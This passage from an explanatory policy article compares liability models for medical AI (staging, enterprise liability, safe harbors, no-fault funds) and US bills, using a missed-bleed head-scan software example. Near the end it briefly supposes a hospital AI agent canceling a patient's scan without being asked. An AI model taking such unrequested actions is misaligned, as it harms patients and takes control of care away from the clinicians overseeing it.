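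| Safe harbor for developers | The hospital or radiologist, if either was negligent | The patient gets nothing if neither was |
| No-fault fund | A fund that developers or hospitals pay into | Careless developers may pay no more than careful ones |

**Liability by stage.** *Nature* published a staging system for medical AI in July 2026. If a law tied liability to such stages, the developer's share could grow as clinicians do less. Patients and insurers would then know in advance who was responsible, which they often don't now. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI as saying that Utah was considering shared liability.

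Developers would want their products classed at a stage where someone else is liable. A program can look assistive even when nobody really reviews its results, as the allegations against Cigna suggest. A law could base the stage on how often reviewers change the result, but a low rate might mean either that the software is very good or that reviewers aren't checking it. Regulators would have to test the reviewers with known errors to tell the difference.

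**Enterprise liability** makes the hospital, rather than individual doctors, liable for all negligent care on its premises. The US government already does this for doctors at veterans' hospitals, where an injured patient sues the United States. The Clinton administration considered a wider version in 1993 but retreated after doctors and malpractice insurers objected.

This proposal suits medical software in some ways, because the hospital chooses the product, sets the workload and can keep the logs, and the patient needs to identify only one defendant. But a cap like the one in the missed-bleed example would leave nearly all of the loss with the hospital. The developer would then have little reason to improve the threshold unless the law also limited such caps or hospitals negotiated better terms.

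In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck suggested "common enterprise liability" for self-driving cars. The companies that built the car would share the loss, and the victim would not have to prove which of them was at fault. Applied to a hospital and its software suppliers, this would keep the patient out of disputes about whose error it was, though the hospital and suppliers would still have to argue with each other about their shares.

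**Safe harbors** can protect a doctor, a hospital or a developer from liability if they meet certain conditions, and the choice of conditions is important. A hospital might qualify by testing the software on its own scans, checking its results every three months and giving radiologists a minimum time per scan. Meeting these conditions would be easier to prove than reasonable care, and hospitals that now do none of these things would have a reason to start.

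The standard for a safe harbor has to keep up with the software. A 5 percent limit on the miss rate might be demanding when a legislature passed it and very lax three years later. By then, better software might miss only 1 percent, but a developer that met the old standard would be immune and have little legal reason to improve. Patients injured by software that met the standard would also have to bear their own losses, unless the law also created a fund to compensate them.

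**No-fault funds** pay injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealanders injured by medical treatment claim from a public scheme and generally can't sue for compensation. In the United States, a tax on each dose of vaccine pays for a program that compensates people with certain vaccine injuries.

For the head-scan software, a fund that paid for every missed bleed would cost each hospital $300,000 a year, or $30 per scan, before administrative costs. The software license costs $20 per scan. The fund would be expensive partly because it would pay the many people who never sue today.

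If every product carried the same $30 charge, a developer would gain nothing by making its software safer. The fund could instead base the charge on results. If retraining reduced the bleeds missed at each hospital from 3 to 2.4, the charge would fall to $24, and a developer with 300 hospitals would save $18 million a year. That saving equals the loss prevented, so the developer would have the right incentive. But the fund would need reliable figures on missed bleeds from hospitals and developers, which would pay more if they reported more.

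The fund would also have to decide which injuries came from AI and which from disease. That is fairly easy when a later scan confirms a missed bleed, and much harder when a patient has a stroke after a chatbot renewed a prescription. In Chan's terms, a fund changes how society pays for compensation but doesn't necessarily improve the record.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

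In the missed-bleed example, the Act would settle whether the software is a product. The patient would still have to prove that something was wrong with it, so the dispute over the threshold and the small bleeds would remain. The Act would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, which might help a hospital challenge the $200,000 cap.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, which deals with the most advanced models, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The act would probably not cover the head-scan software, which does one narrow job. It could matter more if a hospital agent built on an advanced model canceled a patient's scan without being asked. Lawyers could still argue about whether a wrong diagnosis, as opposed to an act like canceling a scan, is an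 "unintended action".

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would give developers a safe harbor from liability when a licensed professional such as a doctor uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of the model and tell professionals about its known limitations. It would lose the protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

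Under the RISE Act, the developer in the missed-bleed example could protect itself from liability by disclosing that its software misses a fifth of small bleeds. Radiologists would be better informed, but the developer would have less reason to fix the problem, even if the fix was cheap. The patient could recover only from the radiologist or the hospital. The AMA wants both disclosure and developer liability.

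None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate then, so other members would have to reintroduce their bills.
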